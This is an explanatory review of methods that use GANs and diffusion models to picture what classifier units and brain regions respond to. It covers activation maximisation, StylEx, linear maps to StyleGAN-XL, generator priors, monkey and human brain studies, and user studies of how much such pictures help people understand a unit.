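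Generated pictures can reveal which features a unit responds to when photographs leave this unclear. Photographs of lawn mowers often include grass, so a unit's strong response to them doesn't show whether it uses the grass. The picture generated for the "lawn mower" unit contained grass, which suggests that the unit responds to it, although the grass could come from the generator's training. In a scene classifier, one hidden unit responds to television screens, and the pictures generated for it showed that it also responds to people on television.

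The pictures also changed as a classifier learned. Early in training, the search for the "swimming trunks" unit produced people against a blue ocean. After about 300,000 training steps, it produced the trunks themselves.

One search may show only one of the things that activate a unit. To find others, Nguyen and colleagues searched for pictures that activated two units at once. When they scored pictures by the sum of the two activations, the unit that was easier to activate dominated, so they also penalized any difference between the two activations. Combining "prison" with "candle" produced a prison seen from outside at night, which the search for "prison" alone had not produced.

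The generator made good pictures for a scene classifier with nearly the same design as CaffeNet, worse ones for the 22-layer GoogLeNet and still worse ones for a 50-layer ResNet. Either the different designs or the greater depth could explain the decline. A researcher could train a new generator for each design, but that would remove much of the method's convenience. Human and animal faces also came out badly when the target was a hidden unit.

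The evidence for the method is mostly visual. Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and they point out that nobody can rigorously measure how easy a picture is to interpret. But some ideas the pictures suggest are easy to test. When the team generated videos for an activity classifier, the frames didn't follow smoothly from one another. They then found that shuffling the frames of a real video hardly changed the classifier's decision, so the classifier was ignoring the order of the frames.

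### Newer versions of activation maximisation

Some recent work still searches without a generator. *SALVE* (2025) changes pixels directly and penalises large values and differences between neighbouring pixels. It targets features from a sparse autoencoder, which may be easier to interpret than units that respond to several things.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a method called MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. The search shifts the waves without changing their strengths, so the balance between coarse and fine detail stays natural. The target is the combined activity of all the neurons that contributed to a prediction, so the picture represents the group rather than any single neuron.

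Other researchers have replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce a picture that strongly activates chosen neurons. The prompt can help a person interpret the picture, but the search may work poorly for textures that are hard to describe in words. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) searches the latent space of a diffusion model at one selected step of its noise removal. It pictures features of the diffusion model itself, so it doesn't explain a separate classifier.

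Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, remove the separate search for each picture. Their system, Vis-Lens, trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it. The inputs are CLIP's descriptions of images. During training, the system pulls the codes of images that raise the target's activity towards one centre, and the codes of images that lower it towards another. The allowed spread around each centre is:

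spread = λ ÷ |r|

Here r is the target's response to the image minus its average response, and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, an image with a response of 4 has a spread of 0.25, while one with a response of 0.5 has a spread of 2. The arrangement therefore depends mainly on strong responses and little on weak ones, which may be mostly noise.

To make a picture that a network unit or brain region responds to strongly, Vis-Lens encodes an existing image, moves its code towards the appropriate centre, decodes the result and passes it to a diffusion model. In a test on seven brain regions, Vis-Lens lowered predicted activity more than BrainACTIV, an earlier diffusion method, in all seven, but raised it more in only three. Each target needs its own autoencoder, so picturing thousands of units would mean training thousands of autoencoders.

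### StylEx: a StyleGAN trained with a classifier

A classifier may rely on details that an ordinary GAN doesn't generate. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) therefore includes the classifier being explained in the training of a StyleGAN2. The method, StylEx, explains the classifier's output units, such as "cat" and "dog", but not its hidden units. It produces counterfactuals, which are altered images that show what would change the classifier's decision. For example, enlarging a cat's pupils might lower the classifier's probability for "cat".

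The changes take place in StyleSpace, the set of channel scales that StyleGAN2 computes from w. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) notes that a single scale often controls one visible property.

During training, an encoder E turns a photograph x into a code w. StylEx joins w to the classifier's output C(x), and the generator uses both to make a reconstruction x′. The total loss is:

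loss = adversarial loss + smoothing term + reconstruction loss + classifier loss

The adversarial loss comes from the discriminator, and the smoothing term is the one from StyleGAN2. The other two are:

reconstruction loss = ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁

classifier loss = Σ C(x′) × log(C(x′) ÷ C(x)), summed over classes

The reconstruction loss compares pixels, perceptual features and codes. The classifier loss is zero if the classifier gives the same probabilities for the photograph and its reconstruction. If it gives 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog" on the photograph, but 60% and 40% on the reconstruction, the loss is about 0.31. The classifier loss pushes the generator to reproduce the details that affect the classifier's output, even if they cover very few pixels.

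A procedure called AttFind then looks for style coordinates that change the decision. To find those that make dogs look more like cats to the classifier, it works as follows:

1. Take a set of photographs that the classifier labels "dog".
2. Raise and lower every style coordinate in turn, and record how much the output for "cat" changes in each photograph.
3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase. Ignore any coordinate that increases the output in both directions.
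4. Remove the photographs in which this change had a large effect.
5. Repeat with the remaining photographs.

Removing photographs helps the procedure find coordinates that complement one another. In this invented example, an increase above 1 counts as a large effect:

| Style coordinate | Photograph A | Photograph B | Photograph C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
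| Ear size | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| Pupil size | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.87 |

AttFind first selects ear shape and removes photographs A and B. Only C remains, so AttFind selects pupil size next, although ear size had a higher average at the start.

Lang and colleagues tested whether changing up to ten coordinates could reverse the classifier's decision on 1,000 images. They also ran a user study of the top six coordinates. Each user saw two animations of one coordinate changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same coordinate, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The comparison method used an ordinary StyleGAN2 and chose the coordinates whose values differed most between the classes.

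| Classifier | Decisions reversed, StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier | Decisions reversed, StylEx | Correct answers, comparison method | Correct answers, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 96.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% | 65.0% | 93.3% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% | – | – |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 91.6% |
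| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% | – | – |

Including the classifier in the GAN's training made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinal images. Without it, all the generated retinas were classified as "healthy", so no change of style could show the disease. Cats and dogs differ in many ways, and reversing 94% of the classifier's decisions between them required changing 40 style coordinates.

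In a second study, users described each change in one to four words. Everyone mentioned glasses for the top coordinate of the perceived-age classifier. StylEx had found that the classifier used glasses to estimate age. Glasses don't make a person older, so this may be a bias from its training photographs.

The main drawback is that every new classifier needs its own StyleGAN. Schutte, Moindrot and colleagues (2021), in *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images*, trained StyleGAN2 without the classifier and then fitted a logistic regression to predict the classifier's decision from w. The regression gives one direction in W along which the decision becomes more or less likely. Moving a knee X-ray along this direction gradually narrowed the joint and added bony growths as the predicted arthritis became worse. Because both changes happened together,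 the pictures couldn't show which one affected the classifier's decision more. StyleGAN2 also reproduced images of lymph-node tissue poorly, perhaps because it rarely generated tissue types that were uncommon in its training set.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) edits medical images using a StyleGAN without guidance from the classifier, on the grounds that guidance can produce changes that reflect the classifier's biases instead of realistic differences between patients. That is a good reason to leave guidance out when studying the disease. StylEx is better suited to studying the classifier, since the goal is then to find those biases.

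*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) builds a StyleGAN into the classifier. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for concepts, then uses those scores to choose a class. This one bases its concepts on W+ codes, so StyleGAN can draw them. This could make a new classifier easier to inspect, but it can't explain an already trained ResNet50.

### A linear map from ResNet50 to StyleGAN-XL

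*Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) studies the 2,048 hidden units in ResNet50's penultimate layer, the last before the class outputs. This layer averages each channel over the whole image, so a unit has one value per image instead of an activation map.

Their method needs a trained classifier and a trained StyleGAN-XL, but leaves the weights of both unchanged:

1. Choose a class, draw a random z, and let StyleGAN-XL compute w and make a picture.
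2. Run ResNet50 on the picture and record the 2,048 values, called r.
3. Repeat this until there are 5,000 correctly classified pictures for each class.
4. Fit a linear map from r to w by least squares.
5. Change one value in r, compute the new w, and generate the new picture.

The map is w̃ = Ar + b, where w̃ is the predicted code, A is a table of 512 × 2,048 weights and b is a list of 512 constants. Fitting it takes little computation, and researchers can then picture every unit without a new search.

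Suppose, for example, that r and w̃ each have two numbers, and the map is w̃₁ = 2r₁ + r₂ and w̃₂ = −r₁ + 4r₂. For r = (3, 1), the code w̃ is (7, 1). Raising the first unit by 1 gives (9, 0), a change of (2, −1). Because the map is linear, the change would be the same for any other starting picture, so the method in effect assigns each unit one direction in W.

Wehrheim and colleagues found a unit that changed the size of a mushroom's cap in several kinds of fungi. This shared effect is less surprising if one linear map covers them all, because the map moves w in the same direction for every kind. The result still isn't guaranteed, since the same step in W could have looked different from one fungus to another.

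### How similar are the two spaces?

A linear map can work well only if ResNet50 and StyleGAN-XL arrange pictures in similar ways. Wehrheim and colleagues tested this by repeatedly choosing five ImageNet classes at random, with 100 pictures from each. A clustering method separated the classes about equally well in both spaces. The team also measured how similar each pair of pictures was in r and in w, and the two sets of measurements were highly correlated.

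These tests mostly show that both spaces separate classes. This is expected of W, because StyleGAN-XL computes w from a class vector as well as z. The correlation could be high even if the two spaces arranged pictures within a class quite differently. With 500 pictures in five equal classes, about 20% of the pairs come from the same class. If those pairs scored 0.5 higher for similarity in both spaces, and all other variation were independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation would be about 0.80, even though the spaces would have only the separation of classes in common.

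The cycle test is more informative. The GAN generates a picture from a new w, ResNet50's activity on that picture is mapped to a code w̃, and the GAN generates a second picture from w̃. The second picture looked very similar to the first, and w̃ was much closer to w than the codes of randomly selected pictures were. Other pictures of the same breed would be a stricter comparison, because a map that recovered only the breed would still produce a code closer to w than the codes of pictures of other breeds.

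Wehrheim and colleagues also tried two non-linear maps, each with one hidden layer. These did about as well as the linear map for ResNet50, AlexNet and IP-IRM, a ResNet50 designed to separate features. They did better than the linear map for DenseNet-201, which had the largest penultimate layer of the four networks.

### Measuring what one unit changes

To picture a unit, the researchers raise its value step by step from the lowest to the highest found in their data, keeping the other 2,047 values fixed. This produces a series of pictures in which, for example, a dog's ears become longer.

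2,048 such series are too many to study by eye, so Wehrheim and colleagues automated the comparison. They labelled five pictures per class by hand and trained a segmentation network to find nine parts of a dog: nose, snout, eyes, ears, tongue, head, body, legs and tail. They then measured each part's area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle, which gave 45 measurements per picture.

A sparsity score shows whether a unit changes one part or many:

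s = (√k − L₁ ÷ L₂) ÷ (√k − 1)

Here k is the number of measurements, L₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. When k = 9, a unit that changes only the ears scores 1, and a unit that changes all nine parts equally scores 0. If the ears change by 4, the head changes by 3, and nothing else changes, then L₁ is 7, L₂ is 5, and the score is (3 − 1.4) ÷ 2 = 0.8.

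The score does not depend on the size of the change. A unit that makes the ears only slightly longer scores 1 as long as nothing else changes, so a researcher also needs to check whether the effect is visible.

For five breeds of dog, a few units had very high sparsity, including units for longer legs, larger eyes and longer ears, but most changed several parts together. Changes to the snout, ears and head often overlapped, perhaps partly because enlarging the whole head also enlarges the snout and ears.

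The researchers also found that relatively few units changed the tongue, while many changed the head. For each type of measurement, the sizes of the changes were roughly normally distributed across the units, rather than near zero for all but a few. Wehrheim and colleagues therefore suggest that several units may represent one feature together. If so, the picture for any single unit shows only part of how ResNet50 represents that feature.

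A separate method tracked matching points between pictures without using labels for body parts. It showed that unit 278 mainly moved the dog towards the lower right. The segmentation measurements would have missed this, because a part can move without changing its size, brightness or shape.

### Units that affect the predicted breed

Wehrheim and colleagues changed a unit, generated a new picture, and ran ResNet50 on it to see whether the prediction had changed. They called a unit class-relevant if the probability of the original breed changed by more than 0.15 on average over 100 pictures. Some units were relevant to only one breed, and a few to several. The unit relevant to the most breeds affected visible features such as colour and snout length, and changing it could change the predicted breed. No single unit was class-relevant for the Border Collie.

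An average can hide large differences between pictures. If a unit lowered the probability by 0.8 in 20 pictures and had no effect in the other 80, the average change would be 0.16, enough to count as relevant. Wehrheim and colleagues plotted the full distributions and found that some pictures were much more sensitive than others.

The test measures the effect of the new picture, which may differ from the effect of the unit itself. ResNet50 computes each class output as a weighted sum of the penultimate units, so a unit's weight shows its direct effect without a GAN. But the new picture may also change many other units. If a unit has a small weight for "Chihuahua" but its pictures change the probability of that breed a lot, other units must account for most of the change.

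### Paths from one breed to another

The linear map can also picture changes to many units at once. To turn a pug into a Chihuahua, Wehrheim and colleagues searched for a small change to r that minimised:

loss = −(output for Chihuahua) + 0.6 × (output for pug) − 10 × similarity

The similarity term, which is the cosine of the angle between the codes w̃ before and after the change, helps preserve the rest of the picture. The search stopped when ResNet50 classified the new picture as a Chihuahua, or after 2,000 steps. The researchers then generated pictures at regular intervals along the path.

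The probability of "Chihuahua" rose abruptly, but the pictures just before and after the switch looked the same to a person. The abrupt rise is partly due to the formula that turns outputs into probabilities. With two classes, if the Chihuahua output goes from 2 below the pug output to 2 above it, the probability of "Chihuahua" rises from 12% to 88%. A modest change in the dog's appearance can therefore reverse the decision.

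In the segmentation measurements, the ears grew steadily from pug to Chihuahua, but their brightness stopped rising after the switch. From Border Collie to Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the switch. Different random starting points led to different paths, so a single path shows one possible way to change the decision, not all the features ResNet50 uses.

### Generated dogs and vision transformers

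Wehrheim and colleagues tested the method only on generated pictures and say it isn't ready for real photographs, because generators still can't capture their full variety. However, the classifier and the GAN can be trained on different photographs, since the method also worked for gender and ethnicity classifiers trained on different face datasets from the StyleGAN-XL used to picture them.

The main experiments compare similar classes, especially breeds of dog, so small differences such as ear length stand out. The researchers expect that a map fitted to more varied classes would emphasise larger features.

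The method doesn't yet work for vision transformers. They represent different regions of an image separately, while StyleGAN-XL's w describes the whole image without separating its regions. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) instead reconstructs images directly from these models' features. It also learns transformations of the features that produce specific edits in the reconstructed image. Such a transformation can change many features at once, so the edit doesn't necessarily show what any one unit does.

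### Comparing the methods

| Method | What researchers optimise or train | Does it isolate the unit? | What the pictures show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-guided inversion | A latent code for each picture | No. Other GAN units change too | Pictures in which the matching GAN unit follows a chosen activation map |
| Activation maximisation (Nguyen and colleagues) | A latent code for each picture | Only as the target. Other classifier units can change freely | Pictures that strongly activate the unit |
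| StylEx (Lang and colleagues) | A StyleGAN2 and an encoder for each classifier | No. It isolates a style coordinate in the GAN | A photograph before and after a visible change that affects the decision |
| *Linking in Style* (Wehrheim and colleagues) | One linear map for each classifier | In r, yes. Other units can change in the new picture | A series of pictures as the unit's value rises |

Activation maximisation is the most direct way to study a few hidden units, because it uses the classifier to compute each unit's activity at every step. The linear map is much quicker for thousands of units, but its pictures depend on how well it translates ResNet50's activity into w. A researcher can check a picture from either method by running the classifier on it and recording the activity of all the units. If a picture meant to show a "long ears" unit also strongly activates 40 others, the whole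 group may represent long ears.

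## How much of the picture comes from the generator and how much from the unit?

If a unit responds only to red, a search with a StyleGAN2 trained on cats might return a cat asleep on a red cushion, while one with BigGAN might return a red sports car on a road. The unit accounts for only the colour, and the rest of each picture comes from the generator.

Training limits the pictures a generator can make, and these limits are its prior. The prior can add content unrelated to the unit, and it can leave out content that the unit responds to. A viewer can see and question the added content but can't tell from the picture what was left out.

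### Objects that a generator leaves out

To find out what generators omit, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, compared the objects in generated pictures with those in the training photographs. They ran a segmentation network, as in *GAN Dissection*, over 10,000 pictures of each kind and measured the area that each class of object covered. They summarised the differences as a Fréchet segmentation distance (FSD), which has the same form as FID but uses object areas instead of a classifier's features:

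FSD = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ list the average area of each class in the generated and real pictures, C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of those areas, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one class, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If beds cover 30% of a real picture on average and 26% of a generated one, with standard deviations of 10 and 7 percentage points, the FSD is 16 + 9 = 25.

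| Bedroom pictures compared with real bedroom photographs | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN (the first version) | 22.6 |
| A second sample of real photographs | 5.57 |

StyleGAN came closest to the real photographs, but it still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN for churches produced too few people, cars and fences. Rarity alone can't explain these gaps, because people were more common than fountains in the church photographs.

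The averages don't show what a generator does when a picture ought to contain one of these objects. To find out, Bau and colleagues tried to reconstruct photographs that contained them. Searching for a code z worked badly in a 15-layer generator, so they searched for the activity of an intermediate layer instead. The later layers can produce every picture that the whole generator can, and possibly others, so if they can't reproduce a fence, the whole generator can't either.

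On generated pictures, this search was more than 99% accurate, so the researchers attributed its failures on photographs to the generator. The search may still miss the best reconstruction of a photograph, but its success on generated pictures makes that a less likely explanation. Some objects were left out rather than blurred or distorted. Large human figures disappeared, and the rest of the scene looked as if nobody had been there. De Mitri and colleagues still cite this finding in their 2025 survey.

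The generator may also replace an object it cannot make with one it can. Given a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the bedroom generator produced something like a bed with a white sheet. If a recognition unit responded to tablecloths, a search with this generator might return convincing pictures of beds, and the viewer would not know from looking at them that the unit responded to something else.

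These tests covered generators of bedrooms and churches, so they don't show which objects BigGAN or StyleGAN-XL omits. A researcher could run the same segmentation on either model before using it to picture units.

### Letting neurons guide the search

A researcher can picture the same unit with two generators that have different priors and see which features appear in both sets of pictures. The clearest example comes from neuroscience, where the method resembles activation maximisation except that the score comes from electrodes in an animal's visual cortex instead of a classifier.

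In an earlier study, *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran 252 such searches in two macaques, all with one generator. They recorded from three stages of the visual pathway: the border of areas V1 and V2, where neurons respond to edges; V4, further along; and inferotemporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. The generator, DeePSim, is of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 to picture classifier units. It is less restricted than an ordinary GAN because codes far from any it received in training can produce colours, curves and textures that don't form an object.

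Searches at the V1/V2 border often produced black-and-white contours. Searches in inferotemporal cortex produced fragments, such as rounded pink outlines around dark, eye-like spots. In inferotemporal cortex, the final pictures evoked more activity than the first ones in 71% of searches in one monkey and 83% in the other. They also evoked more activity than reference images chosen because the site responded strongly to them, in 61% and 55% of searches respectively.

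The fragments might mean that these neurons respond to parts of objects. They might also appear because DeePSim rarely makes whole objects, whatever the neurons respond to. It is hard to tell which explanation is right with only one generator.

### The same neurons with BigGAN and DeePSim

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran the search with two generators at once: DeePSim, whose code has 4,096 numbers, and the 256-pixel version of BigGAN-deep, whose code has 256, half for the noise and half for the class vector. Because the search could change the class vector too, BigGAN wasn't confined to one kind of object and could blend several.

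BigGAN's pictures were much closer to ImageNet photographs than DeePSim's, with an FID of about 10 compared with about 197. But DeePSim reproduced randomly chosen photographs much more faithfully, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the target was.

A paired search had five steps:

1. Choose a site where an electrode picks up a response to images, and place the pictures in the part of the visual field that it responds to.
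2. Make 30 starting pictures with each generator. Show the two sets mixed together, each picture for 100 milliseconds followed by a 150-millisecond gap.
3. Score each picture by the site's average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appears.
4. Give the scores to CMA, the search method that tries batches of codes, with a separate search for each generator.
5. Show the new pictures and repeat for 10 to 60 rounds, until the responses level off.

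The study kept 154 paired searches from two macaques. Most recordings combined several neighbouring neurons, so a picture usually reflects the responses of a small group of cells. A search counted as successful if the firing rate in two consecutive rounds was significantly higher than in the first two.

| Area | Successful searches with DeePSim | Successful searches with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
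| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In V1, DeePSim searches raised activity enough to count as a success at all ten sites, but no BigGAN search did. A researcher using only BigGAN might have concluded that these sites had no clear preference.

In posterior inferotemporal cortex, the generators did equally well. Where both searches succeeded, each generator's final pictures evoked an average of 82% of the site's highest response. But the pictures looked very different. At one site, DeePSim ended with a brown curved surface and BigGAN with a bird-like creature on grass. The curve of the bird's neck resembled that surface. At another site, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, while DeePSim produced a patchwork of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place.

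A viewer who saw only BigGAN's picture might have called the first site a bird detector. DeePSim's picture suggests that the curve was enough to activate the site and that BigGAN added the rest of the bird. Although average firing was equal for the two generators, its timing differed. Across these sites, DeePSim's pictures evoked more activity from 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's evoked more from 110 milliseconds onwards. The neurons may respond to local features first and to something more object-like later.

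### How much the pictures have in common

Selected pairs of pictures can exaggerate the agreement, so Wang and Ponce also measured it. They fitted models that predicted a site's firing from the features at each position in the pictures, which showed the regions most closely associated with strong responses. The results from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and 0.004 for different sites. The site therefore had a detectable influence on both pictures, but a weak one by this measure.

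When whole pictures were compared using the features of a recognition network, a DeePSim picture and a BigGAN picture for the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, while pictures from different sites averaged 0.397. The difference was statistically significant but only about a fifth of the standard deviation between pairs, so knowing that two pictures came from the same site would hardly help predict how similar they look overall.

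To divide a picture neatly into a neuron's share and a generator's share, a researcher would also need to compare pictures from one generator for different sites. If two BigGAN pictures for unrelated sites had a similarity of 0.6, for example, changing the generator would matter far more than changing the site. If their similarity were 0.4, the generator would have little effect on this measure.

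BigGAN and DeePSim also differ in design, training and the type of code they take as input, and the study did not test which difference matters most. Its results show that the choice of generator affects the picture, but they do not show that realism or the presence of whole objects is the reason.

### Classifier units favoured DeePSim

Wang and Ponce ran the same paired searches on units of convolutional networks. DeePSim's pictures produced higher activity than BigGAN's in every layer tested, whether the search used gradients or CMA. The gap was smaller in the final layer, whose units stand for object classes, than in earlier layers, but it did not disappear as it did in inferotemporal cortex.

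The researchers attribute this to a known tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture. DeePSim's training may also have contributed to this, since it learned from a classifier's activity. Either way, a BigGAN picture of a classifier's unit probably doesn't show what activates the unit most.

An unnatural-looking image isn't necessarily a fault, since the image that activates a unit most may be an unnatural pattern. BigGAN is useful for finding which realistic pictures activate a unit, and DeePSim for testing whether the unit still activates without the rest of the scene.

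### BigGAN pictures for regions of the human brain

NeuroGen uses BigGAN-deep to make pictures meant to get a strong response from a whole region of the human brain. Scanning a person during the search for these pictures would be too slow, so NeuroGen uses a model to predict the region's response to any picture and searches for pictures with a high predicted response. People then view the finished pictures in a scanner.

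In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) tested the system on three brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and written words. They built the prediction models from scans of eight people. For each region, they made 40 pictures with the highest predicted response and 40 with an average one. They also chose equivalent sets from 72,000 photographs. Six new people then viewed all the sets during functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity.

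The pictures designed for a high response evoked more activity than the average ones in all three regions. In the face and body regions, BigGAN's best pictures evoked about as much activity as the best photographs. In the word region, the photographs evoked more. They showed subjects such as road signs with clear lettering. BigGAN produced objects that normally carry writing, such as speedometers, bottles and watches, but the writing was unreadable. Gu and colleagues suggest that this explains the weaker response.

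BigGAN could make objects that carry writing, such as dials and labels, but not the writing itself, much as the bedroom generator replaced a table with a bed. Someone who had only BigGAN's pictures might therefore conclude that the word region responds to dials and labels.

Synthetic pictures can also evoke activity for reasons unrelated to the intended feature. One face region, near the front of the temporal lobe, responded more to BigGAN's pictures than to photographs in both scanning sessions, although the pictures had been designed for a different face region. The researchers suggest that the synthetic faces may have been more novel and drawn more attention. If so, the region was responding partly to how odd the generated faces looked.

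The second session showed an advantage of generating pictures over choosing photographs. The researchers adjusted the prediction model to each person and made new pictures for the main face region. Three later face regions responded more to pictures made for that person than to pictures made for someone else, but the difference in the main region was not significant. Choosing photographs in the same way had almost no effect. A search can gradually adjust a generated picture's features to suit one person, while photographs have to come from a fixed set.

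These scans measure the average activity of large groups of neurons, so they can't show what any single neuron responds to. They are still good evidence that BigGAN's omissions can change a result.

### Do synthetic pictures help people predict a unit?

A picture that strongly activates a unit may still give a person the wrong idea of what the unit does. Researchers can test this by asking people to predict the unit's response to new photographs.

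*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) did this with channels from throughout InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. Participants saw reference images that strongly activated a channel and others that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate it more. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with a widely used form of activation maximisation (Olah and colleagues, 2017) that doesn't use a GAN.

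The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than beginners. Photographs also worked better than synthetic images when the researchers chose channels whose synthetic images looked especially clear, so an unlucky selection of channels doesn't explain the result.

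The task may favour photographs, since the questions were about photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually want to know how a network handles natural images. They also chose photographs from the extremes of each channel's range, which made the questions easier than those researchers often face.

Photographs may still mislead when features usually occur together, as lawn mowers and grass do. A synthetic image might show one feature alone, such as a dog's eye without the rest of the face, and so help people understand what causes a channel's activity. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea by covering part of a photograph with a square. Participants saw two copies with the square in different places and had to choose the one that activated the channel more. To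 answer well, they had to know which part of the photograph mattered.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, mixed sets, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |

The participants were recruited from an online platform, and each saw only one type of reference. Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did, so the supposed advantage of isolating the cause didn't appear.

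Neither study tested GAN pictures, so their percentages don't apply directly to BigGAN or StyleGAN. GAN pictures might help people more than the synthetic images in these experiments did, because people can recognise what they show. But a GAN that draws a whole dog around an eye brings back the problem that synthetic images were meant to solve. Repeating the same tasks with GAN pictures as another type of reference could show which effect is larger.

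### Different units with the same picture

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that a synthetic image can be unrelated to a unit's behaviour on photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. The circuit passes on the activity of a feather unit if the input is a photograph, and of a doughnut unit if it is synthetic. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a picture of a doughnut.

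The detector was right 99.5% of the time. After the researchers altered every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also altered a ResNet50 so that all 512 units in one layer had nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy. This second method worked because synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. The added parts stayed inactive until the activity exceeded the range for photographs.

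Both manipulations would probably be harder to use against GAN pictures, which look more like photographs and may not raise a unit's activity as much. They would still be possible, since someone could train a detector on BigGAN's pictures. But few people who study a network have reason to suspect such tampering, so it is more practical to ask whether synthetic images mislead people about ordinary networks.

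Geirhos and colleagues tested an unaltered InceptionV1 by comparing the activity that a synthetic image for a class caused in each layer with the activity caused by photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The synthetic images therefore produced high final activity, but the activity in most earlier layers was quite different from that caused by photographs.

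This check was also run on the method of Olah and colleagues, but a researcher could easily run it on GAN pictures. BigGAN's realistic textures would probably give higher scores in the early layers. But a high score wouldn't show how much of the picture came from the unit and how much from the generator. For example, an ordinary photograph of a bird on grass would pass the check even if the unit responded only to the curve of the bird's neck.

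Another of their results applies to any generator. They proved that the images with the highest and lowest activity don't generally determine how a unit responds to everything else. In this invented example, two units have the same highest and lowest images:

| Image | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 10 | 10 |
| Red square | 9 | 1 |
| Blue ball | 1 | 9 |
| Grey wall | 0 | 0 |

Unit A responds mostly to red and unit B mostly to roundness, but a perfect search would return a red ball for both. Unless we know more about the unit, no method of interpreting the images that activate it most and least can guarantee better predictions than always guessing the midpoint of its activation range, which is 5 here.

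The pictures can still be useful evidence, even though the proof rules out a guarantee. People in the experiments predicted the responses of real units better than chance. Pictures at intermediate levels of activity, which unit-guided inversion can also aim for, would give more information than the extremes alone. If unit A turned out to be nearly as active for a red square as for a red ball, roundness would become a much less likely explanation.

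### Ways to avoid misreading a picture

Starting a search from several random codes, as in the red-hat example, can help separate the features needed to activate the unit from those that happened to appear in one picture. With BigGAN, the starting points should include different classes. If the results are a red car, a red bird and a red fruit, the objects probably come from BigGAN rather than the unit.

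A search can also stop before it reaches the highest activity nearby. To check for this, Wang and Ponce varied BigGAN's final code in several directions and recorded the neurons' responses. When the search had raised activity strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve, with a peak inside the tested range. Another 12% gave a steady rise or fall. A steady rise means a better picture lies further in that direction. After weaker searches, 25% gave a bell shape and 36% a steady rise or fall. For a classifier, the same check takes only a few extra images per direction.

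More searches with one generator can't reveal what that generator never makes. Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators to avoid over-interpreting the biases of one. The generators should differ substantially, because a feature could appear in pictures from two of them as a result of shared training. BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL, for example, both learned to make objects from ImageNet. Adding DeePSim would be a stronger test of whether a unit needs a complete object. Adding a generator is simple with activation maximisation, but unit-guided inversion would need a matching unit in each generator, and some generators may not have one.

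Photographs that strongly activate a unit can reveal what the generator failed to draw. If a unit's top photographs are full of readable signs and its BigGAN pictures contain only blurred dials, the generator is the likely reason for the difference. The experiments give mixed evidence that showing both kinds of image together helps in other ways. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people who saw photographs and synthetic images together did no better than those who saw either kind alone. The main benefit of showing both may be that differences between them prompt a further test.

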